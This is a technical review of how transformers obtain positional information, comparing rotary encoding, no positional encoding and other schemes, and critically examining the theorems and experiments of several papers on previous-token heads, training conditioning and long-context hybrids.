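Zuo and colleagues measured the pattern in transformers by comparing, for each position, all pairs of positions up to it. Their score is the fraction of pairs in which the nearer position has the more similar vector, so 0.5 means no order and 1 means perfect order. They trained six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters on four tasks that require position: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and working out how a sequence was reordered. The table gives the range across the four tasks.

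| | Token embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| After training | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.76–0.85 |

The pattern exists before any training, so gradient descent can use it from the first step. But it depends on nearly uniform attention. With initial weights ten times larger than usual, attention was no longer uniform and the pattern disappeared.

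The score measures only whether the order is right, so it can be perfect even when the differences are too small to use. By the formula above, the similarities in row 1,000 are 0.9995 for the previous position and 0.9990 for the one before it. A head would have to multiply them by about 6,000 for the previous position to lead by 3. That is far less than the 3 million required with the raw $1/i$ signal, but the multiplier still grows in proportion to the length. The similarity is also highest at the current position, so the head would again have to exclude the current token.

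The preference for near positions also depends on normalization. In the simple case, the raw dot product of two outputs is $1/i$ for every $j$ up to $i$, so it does not favour near positions. The preference appears only once the vectors have equal lengths, which layer normalization roughly ensures. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Kim and others that agrees with this. In a simplified model, layer normalization makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens.

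Chi and others proposed earlier that the signal is in the lengths of the vectors, since averages over more tokens tend to be shorter. In the simple case, the squared length is exactly $1/i$. Zuo and colleagues found that lengths were well ordered in untrained models but much less so after training, and in one trained example the order was reversed in the last layer. They conclude that length alone can't explain how trained models solve these tasks. The two proposals are still compatible, because averaging over more tokens changes both the length and the direction of the output, and a network can use either or both.

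### What trained models do with the mask

The constructions do not establish what gradient descent learns. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, most of them with inputs of up to 20 items, and tested them on inputs up to twice the training length. Models without positional encoding had the best average rank on the longer inputs, ahead of models with the T5 bias, ALiBi, rotary encoding and sinusoidal encoding.

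On the same inputs, the attention patterns of models without positional encoding were closest to those of models with the T5 bias, which suggests that the models without encoding had learned to represent distance. But the comparison used only the closest pair of heads in each layer. Two models would look alike by this measure if each had one head with nearly uniform attention, so the result is weak evidence about heads that attend a fixed distance back.

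*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that absolute encodings were at a disadvantage in these tests because training never included the later positions, so the ranking doesn't show that the mask supplies better positional information than an encoding does. When training covers all positions, the paper finds absolute encodings more powerful, in theory and in experiments, and it treats the $1/i$ signal as weaker than the information they provide. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives a guarantee of length generalization for a class of simple programs that transformers can implement. The guarantee covers models without positional encoding only if the program uses no fixed offsets or other local positional relations. Programs that do use them need absolute encodings for the guarantee, though a model without the guarantee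 may still generalize.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the causal mask only favours early tokens and does not act as a positional encoding. In a deep network, later tokens use information from earlier ones, which have already absorbed information from still earlier ones, and no information flows the other way. They prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share of the total influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

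Wu and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight item-label pairs followed by a query item, and the model had to output the label that went with the query's class. In some training sets the query always matched the first item, in others the middle or the last one, and in one it matched either the first or the last. To test which position a trained model favoured, they put identical items in two places with different labels. Two-layer models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned a bias toward whichever positions the training data favoured. Those with only the causal mask learned a bias toward the beginning but not toward the middle or the end.

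The result for the end bears directly on fixed-offset attention, because the last label comes immediately before the query and a previous-token head would have been enough to find it. But the experiment is a limited test of the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, since the network had no MLP between its attention layers to turn $1/i$ into a position, and the sequences as described had no start token. Training also never required the models to use position, because matching the query to an item of the same class always gave the right label. The experiment shows which positional shortcuts a small attention-only network learns easily, and a full transformer might do better.

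The models that Han and colleagues trained are a better test, because they had MLPs and layer normalization, and their tasks could not be solved by matching content. With more layers, models without encoding could read some positions beyond the training length:

| Layers | Reading the first token | Reading the previous token | Reading 2, 3 or 5 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | fails |
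| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | below 0.5 |
| 4 | succeeds | 0.74 | below 0.5 |

These accuracies cover only positions beyond the training length, so the longer offsets may still have been learnable within it. Random guessing would give 0.08, so a model with an accuracy of 0.53 has learned something about the previous token.

The shape of the $1/i$ signal can reconcile most of these findings. Positions 1 and 2 differ by 0.5 however long the sequence is, while positions 15 and 16 differ by only 0.004. The first token also needs no curved feature, because it lies at one end of the row, so a model can easily learn to read it and keep doing so on longer sequences. This matches both sets of experiments. Reading the previous token requires finer distinctions as the sequence grows and some way to exclude the current token. Longer offsets require a true peak. On this reading, the mask makes possible what Kazemnejad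 and colleagues say it does, but some of those possibilities are much easier to learn than others, as Wu and colleagues say.

Han and colleagues attribute the success of their deeper models to content and a preference for recent tokens, but they did not examine the attention heads. Their ALiBi results suggest that repeated copying across layers also helps. With two layers, the ALiBi models could read one and two steps back on longer sequences, and with four layers they could also read three steps back. A model that can copy the previous token in one layer can reach two steps back by copying again in the next. Models without positional encoding would start a layer later, since their first layer can't find the previous token, and each further copy would compound the errors of an unreliable head. This would explain why they never reached the longer offsets, though nobody has tested it.

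A related experiment by Han and colleagues used an induction task. These are the accuracies of two-layer models:

| Encoding | Training lengths | Length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Rotary | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Learned absolute | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.98 | 0.26 |

The score of 0.76 is surprisingly high because the usual induction circuit needs a previous-token head in the first layer, which is impossible without positional encoding. One-layer models scored only about 0.25.

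Prefix averages may offer a way around this. If "a" has occurred once, at position 5, it makes up 1/5 of the prefix there, 1/6 at position 6 and 1/7 at position 7. Its share is highest at "a" itself and next highest at the token right after it. A second-layer head that attends to positions with a high share of "a", but not to "a" itself, would therefore attend most to the token that followed. The method becomes unreliable when "a" has occurred several times, and the shares get closer together later in the sequence, which would fit the lower accuracy at length 60. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone inspects the trained heads.

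The preference for early tokens is also weaker in ordinary transformers than Wu and colleagues' theorem implies. Their proof leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so preserve a token's own information. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens, and that influence need not concentrate on the first token if the attention layers' total contribution stays bounded. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, all with ALiBi or rotary encoding, accounting for residual connections of varying strength cut the average error in predicted influence from 0.62 to 0.09. In many of these models, the earliest and most recent tokens had more influence than those in the middle. A general preference for recent tokens could help a previous-token head form, but it does not select a particular distance.

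## Rotary encoding against no encoding in language-model pretraining

A deep enough transformer can work out position from the causal mask, so a model without positional encoding could learn the same attention patterns as a rotary one. But Gelberg and colleagues argue that without encoding, attention is slow at first to develop a preference for particular positions. In their experiments, models without encoding predicted text worse than rotary models throughout pretraining. They also found that removing rotary encoding near the end of training barely hurts a model's performance.

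### A measure of positional preference

Their measure is a weighted sum of a head's attention weights over a sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$A^c = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i} c_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ in every row.}$$

The coefficients $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern of interest. For a previous-token head, $c_{ij}$ is 1 at $j=i-1$ and $-1/(i-1)$ at every other position in the row. A row that puts weight $\alpha$ on the previous token contributes $(i\alpha-1)/(i-1)$ to the sum. This is 0 under uniform attention and 1 when the previous token gets all the weight. In row 8, a weight of one half gives 0.43. Moving the 1 to $j=i$ gives a measure of attention to the current token.

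The gradient of $A^c$ shows how strongly a small change in the parameters could affect the pattern. For a single score it is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial A^c}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac1T\,\alpha_{ij}\Big(c_{ij} - \sum_{r\le i}\alpha_{ir}c_{ir}\Big),$$

which is the usual formula for the push on a score, with $c_{ij}$ in place of the benefit. The values in a row sum to zero under any encoding. The encodings differ in how this gradient reaches the key matrix:

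$$\text{none: } \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} G_{ij}\,q_i h_j^\top, \qquad \text{rotary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} G_{ij}\,\big(R_{j-i}^\top q_i\big) h_j^\top .$$

### A sequence of identical tokens

Suppose every token in the sequence is the same. Without positional encoding, each head averages identical values, and the rest of the network treats every position alike, so the vectors stay identical in every layer. All scores in row $i$ are then equal, so each position gets a weight of exactly $1/i$. In the first formula above, $h_j$ is the same for every $j$, and the pushes in each row cancel. The preference and its gradient are therefore zero for every pattern. The gradient of the loss with respect to the query and key matrices is also zero.

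Barbero and colleagues had already used repeated tokens to prove that a single head without encoding cannot reliably attend to the current or the previous token. They made no claim about multiple layers, whereas this result holds at any depth. It requires every token to be identical, so a distinct start token, as in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, is enough to break the symmetry.

In a rotary head, the rotations give different distances different scores even when the tokens are identical. To prove that this makes the preference nonzero, Gelberg and colleagues choose $c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} - 1/i$, which describes the head's existing pattern. With this choice, the measure is positive unless attention is uniform, and lengthening the query vector sharpens the pattern, so the gradient is not zero. The result guarantees a preference for some pattern, but not necessarily for attention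 to the previous token.

The paper also mistakenly states that the loss gradient on the query and key matrices is zero only in models without positional encoding. When all the values in a sequence are identical, their weighted average is the same for any weights. Rotary encoding lets a head change its attention pattern on such a sequence, but the change cannot affect the loss, so the gradient is still zero.

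### Tokens that are nearly alike

The main theorem covers tokens that differ slightly. It measures how far the vectors entering layer $l$ lie from the averages of the rows they belong to:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \max_{j\le i}\big\|h_j^{(l)} - \bar h_i^{(l)}\big\|, \qquad \bar h_i^{(l)} = \frac1i\sum_{r\le i} h_r^{(l)} .$$

If this spread is at most a small $\varepsilon$ in the first layer, then without encoding the spread, the preference and the preference's gradient are all at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer. This holds with high probability over the random starting weights, and the constants do not depend on sequence length. Let $H$ be the number of heads and $B$ a limit on how much any matrix, MLP or normalization layer can stretch a difference between two vectors. The proof goes as follows:

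1. Nearly identical vectors give nearly identical keys, so each score differs from its row's average by at most $B^2\sqrt H\,\Delta^{(l)}$.
2. The softmax keeps the weights close to uniform. Their differences from $1/i$, added up over the row without regard to sign, are at most the same number.
3. The head's output is therefore close to a plain average of the values, and averaging cannot push vectors further apart. Including the rest of the layer, the new spread is at most $A_1\Delta^{(l)} + A_2(\Delta^{(l)})^2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are constants.
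4. If the initial spread is small enough, each layer multiplies it by at most $2A_1$.
5. Because the pushes in a row sum to zero, $h_j$ in the gradient formula can be replaced by $h_j-\bar h_i$, which is small.

In a rotary head the last step fails, because the shared part of the vectors no longer cancels once the queries are rotated. The loss gradient still shrinks under both encodings, since where a head attends matters little when the values are nearly identical. By the same reasoning, the gradient is at most of order $\varepsilon$ with rotary encoding and $\varepsilon^2$ without. Rotary encoding therefore has the advantage, but the gradient may still be weak even for a preference that could change quickly.

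The constants also grow quickly with depth. Even if $A_1$ were only 1, the limit on the spread would be more than eight million times larger in the last layer of a 24-layer model than in the first. The limit therefore barely constrains the spread in the deeper layers unless the initial vectors are almost identical.

### Small embeddings are not similar embeddings

Gelberg and colleagues justify the theorem's premise by noting that token embeddings start with small random entries. In their half-billion-parameter model, each embedding has 896 entries, with a starting standard deviation of 0.02 if the configuration is read in the usual way. A typical embedding therefore starts with length 0.6, so the embeddings start close together in absolute terms.

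But a normalization layer rescales each vector before attention. The proof's bound on the queries uses these rescaled vectors, which have length $\sqrt d$, about 30 here, where $d$ is the model's width. The spread must be measured on the same vectors. Independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so after rescaling, a token's vector typically lies about 30 from the average of a long row. Starting with embeddings ten times smaller would not change this distance, because normalization would undo the difference in scale.

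With a spread of 30, the limit in the second step is far above 2, the largest value the quantity can take, so the theorem is uninformative for ordinary random embeddings. Its conclusion that attention starts out nearly uniform is still roughly right, because the query and key matrices are so small that a typical score is about 0.36, which changes a weight by a factor of only about 1.4. This is true with or without rotary encoding, since a rotation does not change a vector's length.

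Measurements in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also support this. In a randomly initialized attention block with 32 tokens, the standard deviation of the output at position $i$ fell roughly as $1/\sqrt i$. Averaging unrelated vectors produces this kind of shrinkage, whereas nearly identical vectors would keep their size when averaged.

The premise becomes more realistic after the first layer, because Zuo and colleagues found that this layer's outputs are similar at neighbouring positions. With the starting values above, the average that attention adds should be larger than the token's own embedding up to about position 320. The similarity that matters for the theorem may therefore come from attention rather than from the embeddings.

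### Gradients at the start and loss during training

Gelberg and colleagues also measured the gradient of the preference in untrained models, for attention to the current token and to the previous token. In every layer, both gradients were larger with rotary encoding than without encoding, and the gap widened with depth. This fits the idea that averaging gives the vectors a growing shared part, which cancels only when there is no encoding. The theorem does not predict the widening, because it gives only an upper limit, which rises with depth.

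We cannot infer from a larger gradient how many steps a head takes to form. The models were trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which can partly compensate for small gradients. The loss also has to favour the attention pattern, and the values have to carry useful information first, as in the experiments by Bietti and colleagues. Gelberg and colleagues do not report when previous-token heads appeared in either model.

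The model with rotary encoding and the model without encoding each had 494 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps on about 16 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model without encoding had a higher loss throughout training. Its final perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 23.77, against 21.72 with rotary encoding.

A delay in forming positional heads would not easily explain a gap that lasts this long. In the three larger models that Xu studied, previous-token and induction circuits formed within the first 2.1% of training. That corresponds only roughly to step 336 here, because those models trained on far more data. Even if the heads formed several hundred steps late, the model without positional encoding would have had most of training to catch up. It may instead have a lasting disadvantage, because it needs at least one layer to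 create a positional signal and that signal gets less precise later in the text.

Larger models show a gap too. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 750 billion tokens. Validation loss was 1.52 with rotary encoding and 1.58 without, so perplexity was about 6% higher without it. Gelberg and colleagues found a 9% difference in smaller models, but they used different data, so the comparison doesn't establish that the gap shrinks with scale.

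In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying how much of each query and key received rotary encoding. Models that rotated about 10% or more of the components reached nearly the same loss as fully rotary ones. Models without positional encoding ended with higher loss, as did 1-billion-parameter models that rotated only two components per head.

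The next table gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, for one set of 1-billion-parameter models with 64 components per head.

| Components rotated | Rotary pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 27.71 |
| 6 | 3 | 23.25 |
| 64 | 32 | 22.99 |

Khan and colleagues found broadly similar scores on nine of ten multiple-choice benchmarks whatever fraction of the components they rotated, so the disadvantage shows mainly in predicting text. The jump between one and three pairs may arise because a single fast-rotating pair reaches nearly the same angle at different distances, and additional pairs distinguish those distances. Khan and colleagues did not examine the attention heads, so this explanation is untested.

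### Removing rotary encoding late in training

If a model needs rotary encoding only to learn, it should be able to work without it afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues tested this by removing the encoding from every layer partway through training and then continuing, still on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Steps with rotary encoding | Steps without | Final validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |
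| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |

Gelberg and colleagues trained a model for 14,000 steps with rotary encoding and then 2,000 steps without it. It performed about as well as a model trained with rotary encoding for all 16,000 steps, but the learning rates differed. For the last 2,000 steps, the first model's learning rate was restarted with a peak of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 for the main run. A rotary model with the same restart might also have improved, so the result does not establish that removing rotary encoding does not hurt performance.

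An explanation based on initialization does not easily account for the intermediate run. Removing rotary encoding at step 8,000, long after the first gradient updates, left the model clearly worse than removing it at step 14,000, even though the model had four times as many steps to adapt. Rotary encoding evidently kept helping well into the second half of training, when a theorem about random starting weights no longer applies.

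Removing the encoding leaves all the trained weights in place, including the embeddings, the MLPs and the heads that match content. The final model's advantage could therefore come from better versions of these parts as easily as from positional heads. The experiment shows that a model without encoding can reach this perplexity from a good starting point, but not which part of that starting point matters.

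Removing the encoding also turns a rotary previous-token head into one that averages the whole prefix. The head's queries and keys are nearly constant, so without the rotations it gives every earlier token nearly the same score. A model needs such averages to obtain position from the mask, so the old previous-token heads may supply a positional signal to later layers, which could then learn to find the previous token again. Nobody has yet checked whether this happens during the final 2,000 steps.

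The method also worked on models that others had already trained. After its rotary encoding was removed, SmolLM, a language model with 362 million parameters, recovered over 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original training data. With further training, its average over six benchmarks rose from 53.1 before removal to 53.4, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version's rose from 60.3 to 60.6. The extra training may account for these small gains.

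### Finding information in longer texts

Gelberg and colleagues wanted to remove the encoding mainly so that models could handle longer texts. To test the half-billion-parameter models, they hid several numbers in texts twice the training length and asked the models to retrieve them. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Model | Numbers for several keys | Number for one key | All numbers for one key |
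|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with rescaled speeds (NTK method) | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Rotary, then removed | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The model that lost its encoding did best on all three tests. On texts longer than those in training, Gelberg and colleagues multiply its attention scores by $1+0.412\ln s$, where $s$ is the text's length relative to the training length. This factor, which is 1.29 at twice the training length, offsets the attention weight lost to the additional tokens. They fitted it on held-out text of the target length. They describe this adjustment only for models that had lost their encoding, so it may explain part of the lead over the model that never had an encoding.

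These tests require the model to find a number by its key, wherever it appears, so they do not show whether a head can still read a fixed distance back. Rescaling the rotary speeds, the usual way to extend a rotary model, does little harm to positional heads because it mainly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly, and these heads rely mostly on fast pairs. In a positional head of a small Qwen2.5 model, the average attention pattern barely changed after rescaling. Heads that match content over long distances changed much more, and Gelberg and colleagues say this is why rescaled models struggle to retrieve distant information.

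### Rotary encoding in only some layers

Yang and colleagues kept rotary encoding throughout training but used it only in every second layer. When they tested how these models retrieve a hidden sentence, they found that the two kinds of layer had developed different roles, although the training objective did not require this. The layers without encoding put substantial attention weight on the hidden sentence, while the rotary layers put almost none there and favoured recent tokens more strongly than the layers of an ordinary rotary model did.

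The layers without encoding still depended on the rotary ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model with different rotary constants, which directly affect only the rotary layers. Raising the constant from 10,000 to 4 million slows the rotation of nearly all the pairs. The rotary layers then put less weight on recent tokens, and the weight that the layers without encoding put on the hidden sentence fell from 0.077 to 0.037. The retrieval score at 128,000 tokens fell from 8.0 to 6.2 out of 10.

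Limiting the rotary layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens, with the constant kept at 10,000, raised that score to 9.6. For their final design, Yang and colleagues placed three rotary layers, each limited to 4,096 tokens, before every layer without encoding. They trained this model and a fully rotary one on 5 trillion tokens. The mixed model scored 59.5 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 57.5 for the fully rotary model, but was slightly worse on some other tests. On a harder set of retrieval tasks at 256,000 tokens, the mixed model scored 74.8 and the fully rotary model 57.1.

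Removing explicit position from a quarter of the layers did not bring back the disadvantage of models without any encoding. This is partly because the first layer without encoding comes after three rotary layers, so it does not face the permutation problem of an unencoded first layer. In *SWAN*, Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues also combine short-range rotary layers with layers that have no encoding, and rescale attention scores on longer texts. They report strong performance beyond the training length without extra training on long texts.

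Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Models that combined rotary attention with attention without positional encoding reached a lower training loss than fully rotary models, even when every layer could attend to the whole text. In most of their comparisons, the best ratio within a layer was three rotary heads to one head without encoding.

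Liu and colleagues also tested models with equal numbers of rotary heads and heads without positional encoding, adding random noise to one kind at a time. Noise in the rotary heads hurt performance on long-text tasks more, although the heads without encoding were better at locating the relevant information. The heads without encoding apparently rely on the rotary heads. These results complicate the claim that rotary encoding makes training easier, since replacing some of it improved training. The model seems to need a reliable source of local position information somewhere in the network, but not in every head.

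*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports that layers whose attention is restricted to nearby tokens pass relative position on to later layers that have no positional encoding, even when the local layers have no rotary encoding themselves. In that case, the position information comes from the attention window, because a token's vector depends on which tokens fall just before it.

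The most direct test, in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), gives models built-in access to neighbouring tokens by adding "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. In effect, these layers provide a short fixed-offset pattern that attention would otherwise have to learn. Models with no positional encoding scored close to zero on the paper's synthetic tasks, but with Canon layers they matched rotary models that had the same layers, and slightly outperformed them on a test of reasoning depth. They also performed about as well as those rotary models in ordinary language-model pretraining.

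This is stronger evidence than the gradient measurements that models without encoding fall behind because they struggle to find nearby tokens. But rotary encoding does more than help locate neighbours. With Canon layers, models that rotated a quarter of the components did better than both fully rotary models and models with no encoding.

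## How positional encoding affects the conditioning and stability of training

An encoding might also speed up training by improving its conditioning, which describes how evenly the loss curves in different directions. When the curvature is uneven, a learning rate low enough to keep training stable in the most curved directions makes progress slow in the flattest ones. For example, suppose the loss is $\frac12(100a^2+b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 brings $a$ to zero in one step but shrinks $b$ by only 1% per step, so $b$ needs about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. With a learning rate above 0.02, $a$ overshoots zero by more each step and training diverges.

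Gu and colleagues argue that rotary encoding has better conditioning because it multiplies content and position instead of adding them. In their experiments, rotary models learned one positional task fastest, but their proof does not establish why.

### Adding and multiplying position

In a Toeplitz matrix, each entry depends only on the distance between its row and its column, so every diagonal repeats a single number:

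$$B=\begin{pmatrix} b_0 & b_{-1} & b_{-2}\\ b_1 & b_0 & b_{-1}\\ b_2 & b_1 & b_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A relative bias adds a Toeplitz matrix to the content scores, and the causal mask removes the part above the main diagonal. A previous-token head has a large $b_1$, the bias for a distance of one. Gu and colleagues assume that the position–position term of absolute encodings is Toeplitz too. This is an idealization, since with learned or sinusoidal vectors a head can score the same distance differently in different rows.

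In a rotary head, one pair of components contributes $r_{ij}\cos(\theta(i-j)-\gamma_{ij})$ to the score, where $r_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ depend on the two tokens. Distance can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a match between tokens. This means a single head can give "a" three steps back and "b" five steps back a higher total score than "a" five steps back and "b" three steps back. With a relative bias, these two totals are always equal.

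Gu and colleagues write the whole rotary score as the entry-by-entry product of a content matrix and one Toeplitz matrix of rotations. This is exact only for a single pair of coordinates. With more pairs, the exact score is a sum of such products, one for each pair. For example, if two pairs contribute equal amounts and their rotations differ by 180 degrees, the contributions cancel, whereas applying one rotation to their sum would leave its length unchanged.

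### What the spectral argument proves

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Together they form its spectrum. Gu and colleagues claim that multiplying a Toeplitz content matrix by a Toeplitz matrix of rotations makes its spectrum more compact, provided that both are positive definite, meaning that all their eigenvalues are positive. Their proof uses the fact that the eigenvalues of a very large Toeplitz matrix fill the range of a certain sum of cosines. For non-negative weights $w_k$ and a rotation speed $\theta_k$ at each distance $k$, they show that

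$$\max_\omega\Big|\sum_k 2w_k\cos(k\omega+k\theta_k)\Big| \;\le\; \max_\omega\Big|\sum_k 2w_k\cos(k\omega)\Big| = 2\sum_k w_k .$$

This inequality limits the size of the largest eigenvalue but not its ratio to the smallest, which is what conditioning depends on.

The assumptions also rule out any effect. Every entry of the rotation matrix is a complex number of length 1, so the matrix cannot be positive definite when there is more than one position. If the assumption is relaxed to allow zero eigenvalues, the matrix must rotate at a single speed, and multiplying by it then leaves every eigenvalue of the content matrix unchanged.

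Actual attention scores are real numbers, and rotary encoding can narrow the range of their matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose two adjacent tokens match themselves with score 1 and each other with score 0.9. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 19. A rotary pair that turns by one radian per token multiplies the 0.9 by $\cos 1 = 0.54$, which changes the eigenvalues to 1.49 and 0.51 and lowers the ratio to 2.9. But a positive definite Toeplitz matrix has its largest entries on the main diagonal, so a head with such scores would attend to the current token, and the argument does not apply to previous-token heads.

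The link to optimization is even weaker. Gu and colleagues cite the general result that gradient methods converge faster when eigenvalues lie close together, but that result concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, not the score matrix they produce. Adding 100 to every score drastically changes the matrix's eigenvalues but leaves the attention weights, the loss and the gradient on the scores unchanged.

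Han and colleagues found condition numbers of $10^4$ to $10^{11}$ for sinusoidal encoding, which are more relevant because they describe the features that a trainable matrix acts on. Their one-head sinusoidal models still exceeded 80% accuracy at the training lengths on all four fixed-offset tasks within 2,000 steps, as did the rotary and learned absolute models. Directions that barely affect the training scores are slow to learn, but a model can solve the training task without them. In these experiments, the harm appeared on longer sequences.

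### Measuring distance and counting words

Gu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer on two artificial tasks. In the first, each sequence contains two trigger words and the model must classify the distance between them. In the second, the model must count how many words from a list of 20 occur in the sequence, so position is irrelevant. They compared rotary encoding, absolute vectors, the T5 bias, ALiBi, no encoding and random position vectors, with five random starts each.

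On the distance task, rotary models learned fastest, reached the highest test accuracy and had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. Models with absolute vectors came second. Models with random vectors fitted the training examples but did not generalize to new ones, ALiBi models did poorly, and models with the T5 bias or no encoding failed entirely.

The T5 result is surprising because T5's bias makes the attention weight on a trigger word depend on the word's distance, and later layers could use that weight to classify the distance. Models without positional encoding can also recover position from the causal mask. These failures may therefore come from training rather than from limits on what the models can represent. All the models in this comparison used a learning rate of 0.0001, which may have suited some encodings better than others.

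The next table gives test accuracy in percent. It includes multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design in which each query and key has a rotated part and an unrotated part.

| Model | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.6 | 69.4 |
| No encoding | 3.5 | 77.7 |
| MLA | 88.3 | 97.4 |

Gu and colleagues say rotary encoding performs strongly on the counting task, but it scored eight points lower than the model with no encoding. Leaving part of each query and key unrotated cannot alone explain MLA's score on this task, since the model with no rotation at all scored only 77.7. MLA also compresses keys and values, among other changes.

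### Positional work gathers in one early head

Gu and colleagues tested which heads the distance task depends on by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. In the rotary model, removing a single first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. An eight-layer model behaved the same way. With the T5 bias or ALiBi, many heads contributed to the task. With absolute vectors, several early heads mattered.

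Adding absolute position vectors to the rotary model spread the work across heads in the first layer, but one dominant head appeared in a deeper layer. In models where only some heads used rotary encoding, the dominant head was sometimes in the second or third layer. With MLA, no single head was indispensable.

This concentration does not mean rotary models have trouble learning a positional head. Accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used rotary encoding, so training did not need 16 candidates to produce one that worked. But a model with only one such head has no backup if later training or pruning damages it. GPT-2 small, by contrast, still made nearly the same prediction after a forum analyst redirected one of its previous-token heads.

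The pattern may not carry over to fixed-offset heads. It did not appear on the counting task, and Gu and colleagues link it to tasks where content and position interact, whereas a fixed-offset head ignores content. Even when content and position interact, the pattern does not always appear. Singh and colleagues trained a two-head rotary model in which the last token sets the offset to 1 or 3. The model was perfectly accurate at the training lengths, but they could not attribute the offset of 3 to either head alone. Large rotary language models also each have several previous-token heads.

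Gu and colleagues offer a proof that the concentration is inherent in rotary encoding. It starts from a condition under which the gradient is sure to carry a signal for the right distance:

$$\alpha\,\eta > C\,\chi .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest attention weight on the target across the examples, and $\chi$ is the largest norm of any row of attention weights. The term $\eta$ measures how strongly the target's value affects the loss, and $C$ is an upper bound on that effect for any value. By these definitions, $\eta$ is at most $C$, and $\alpha$ is at most $\chi$ because a single weight cannot exceed the norm of its row. The condition therefore never holds.

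The proof also fails to establish a difference between rotary encoding and ALiBi. It uses pairs of sequences that differ in one token, along a direction that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both map to zero, so that their gradients cancel under ALiBi. The gradients of the same pairs also cancel under rotary encoding, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. The concentration is therefore an experimental finding without a proven cause.

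### What gradient flow conserves

Some combinations of weights never change during gradient flow, whatever the data. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) worked out all of these conserved quantities for an attention layer. Rotary encoding removes most of the quantities that link the query and key weights, but none that link the value and output weights.

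Take a head of width 2 and let each token's vector be a single number. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ then reduce to a query direction $a=(a_1,a_2)$ and a key direction $b=(b_1,b_2)$. Without positional encoding, the scores depend on the weights only through $a\cdot b$, so gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=g\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=g\,a,$$

with the same number $g$ in both equations. Three quantities then stay constant: $a_1^2-b_1^2$, $a_2^2-b_2^2$ and $a_1a_2-b_1b_2$. For the last of these, the rate of change is $g(b_1a_2+a_1b_2-a_1b_2-b_1a_2)=0$. Sinusoidal encoding changes only the inputs, so it conserves the same three.

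Rotary encoding leaves only $a_1^2+a_2^2-b_1^2-b_2^2$ conserved. Suppose the pair turns by 90° per token, the query and key directions both start at $(1,0)$, and the gradient raises only the score at distance 1. The query moves towards the key turned back by 90°, and the key moves the opposite way. After a step of size 0.1, the query is at $(1,-0.1)$ and the key is at $(1,0.1)$. Both squared lengths are now 1.01, so their difference is still zero, but $a_1a_2-b_1b_2$ has changed from 0 to −0.2.

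Without rotation, the three laws would have kept the query and key directions identical throughout training. In a rotary head that starts with identical directions, they must separate, because the query must end up pointing along the key turned back by $K$ steps. For a head of width 64, rotation reduces the number of conserved quantities linking the query and key weights from 2,080 to 32, one for each rotary pair.

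The remaining laws limit the imbalance between the query and key weights of a rotary pair, but they do not guarantee stability. If the query weights grow, the key weights must grow too, and both can grow without limit. The theorem covers a single attention layer under gradient flow, not Adam, which most of the experiments on fixed-offset heads used.

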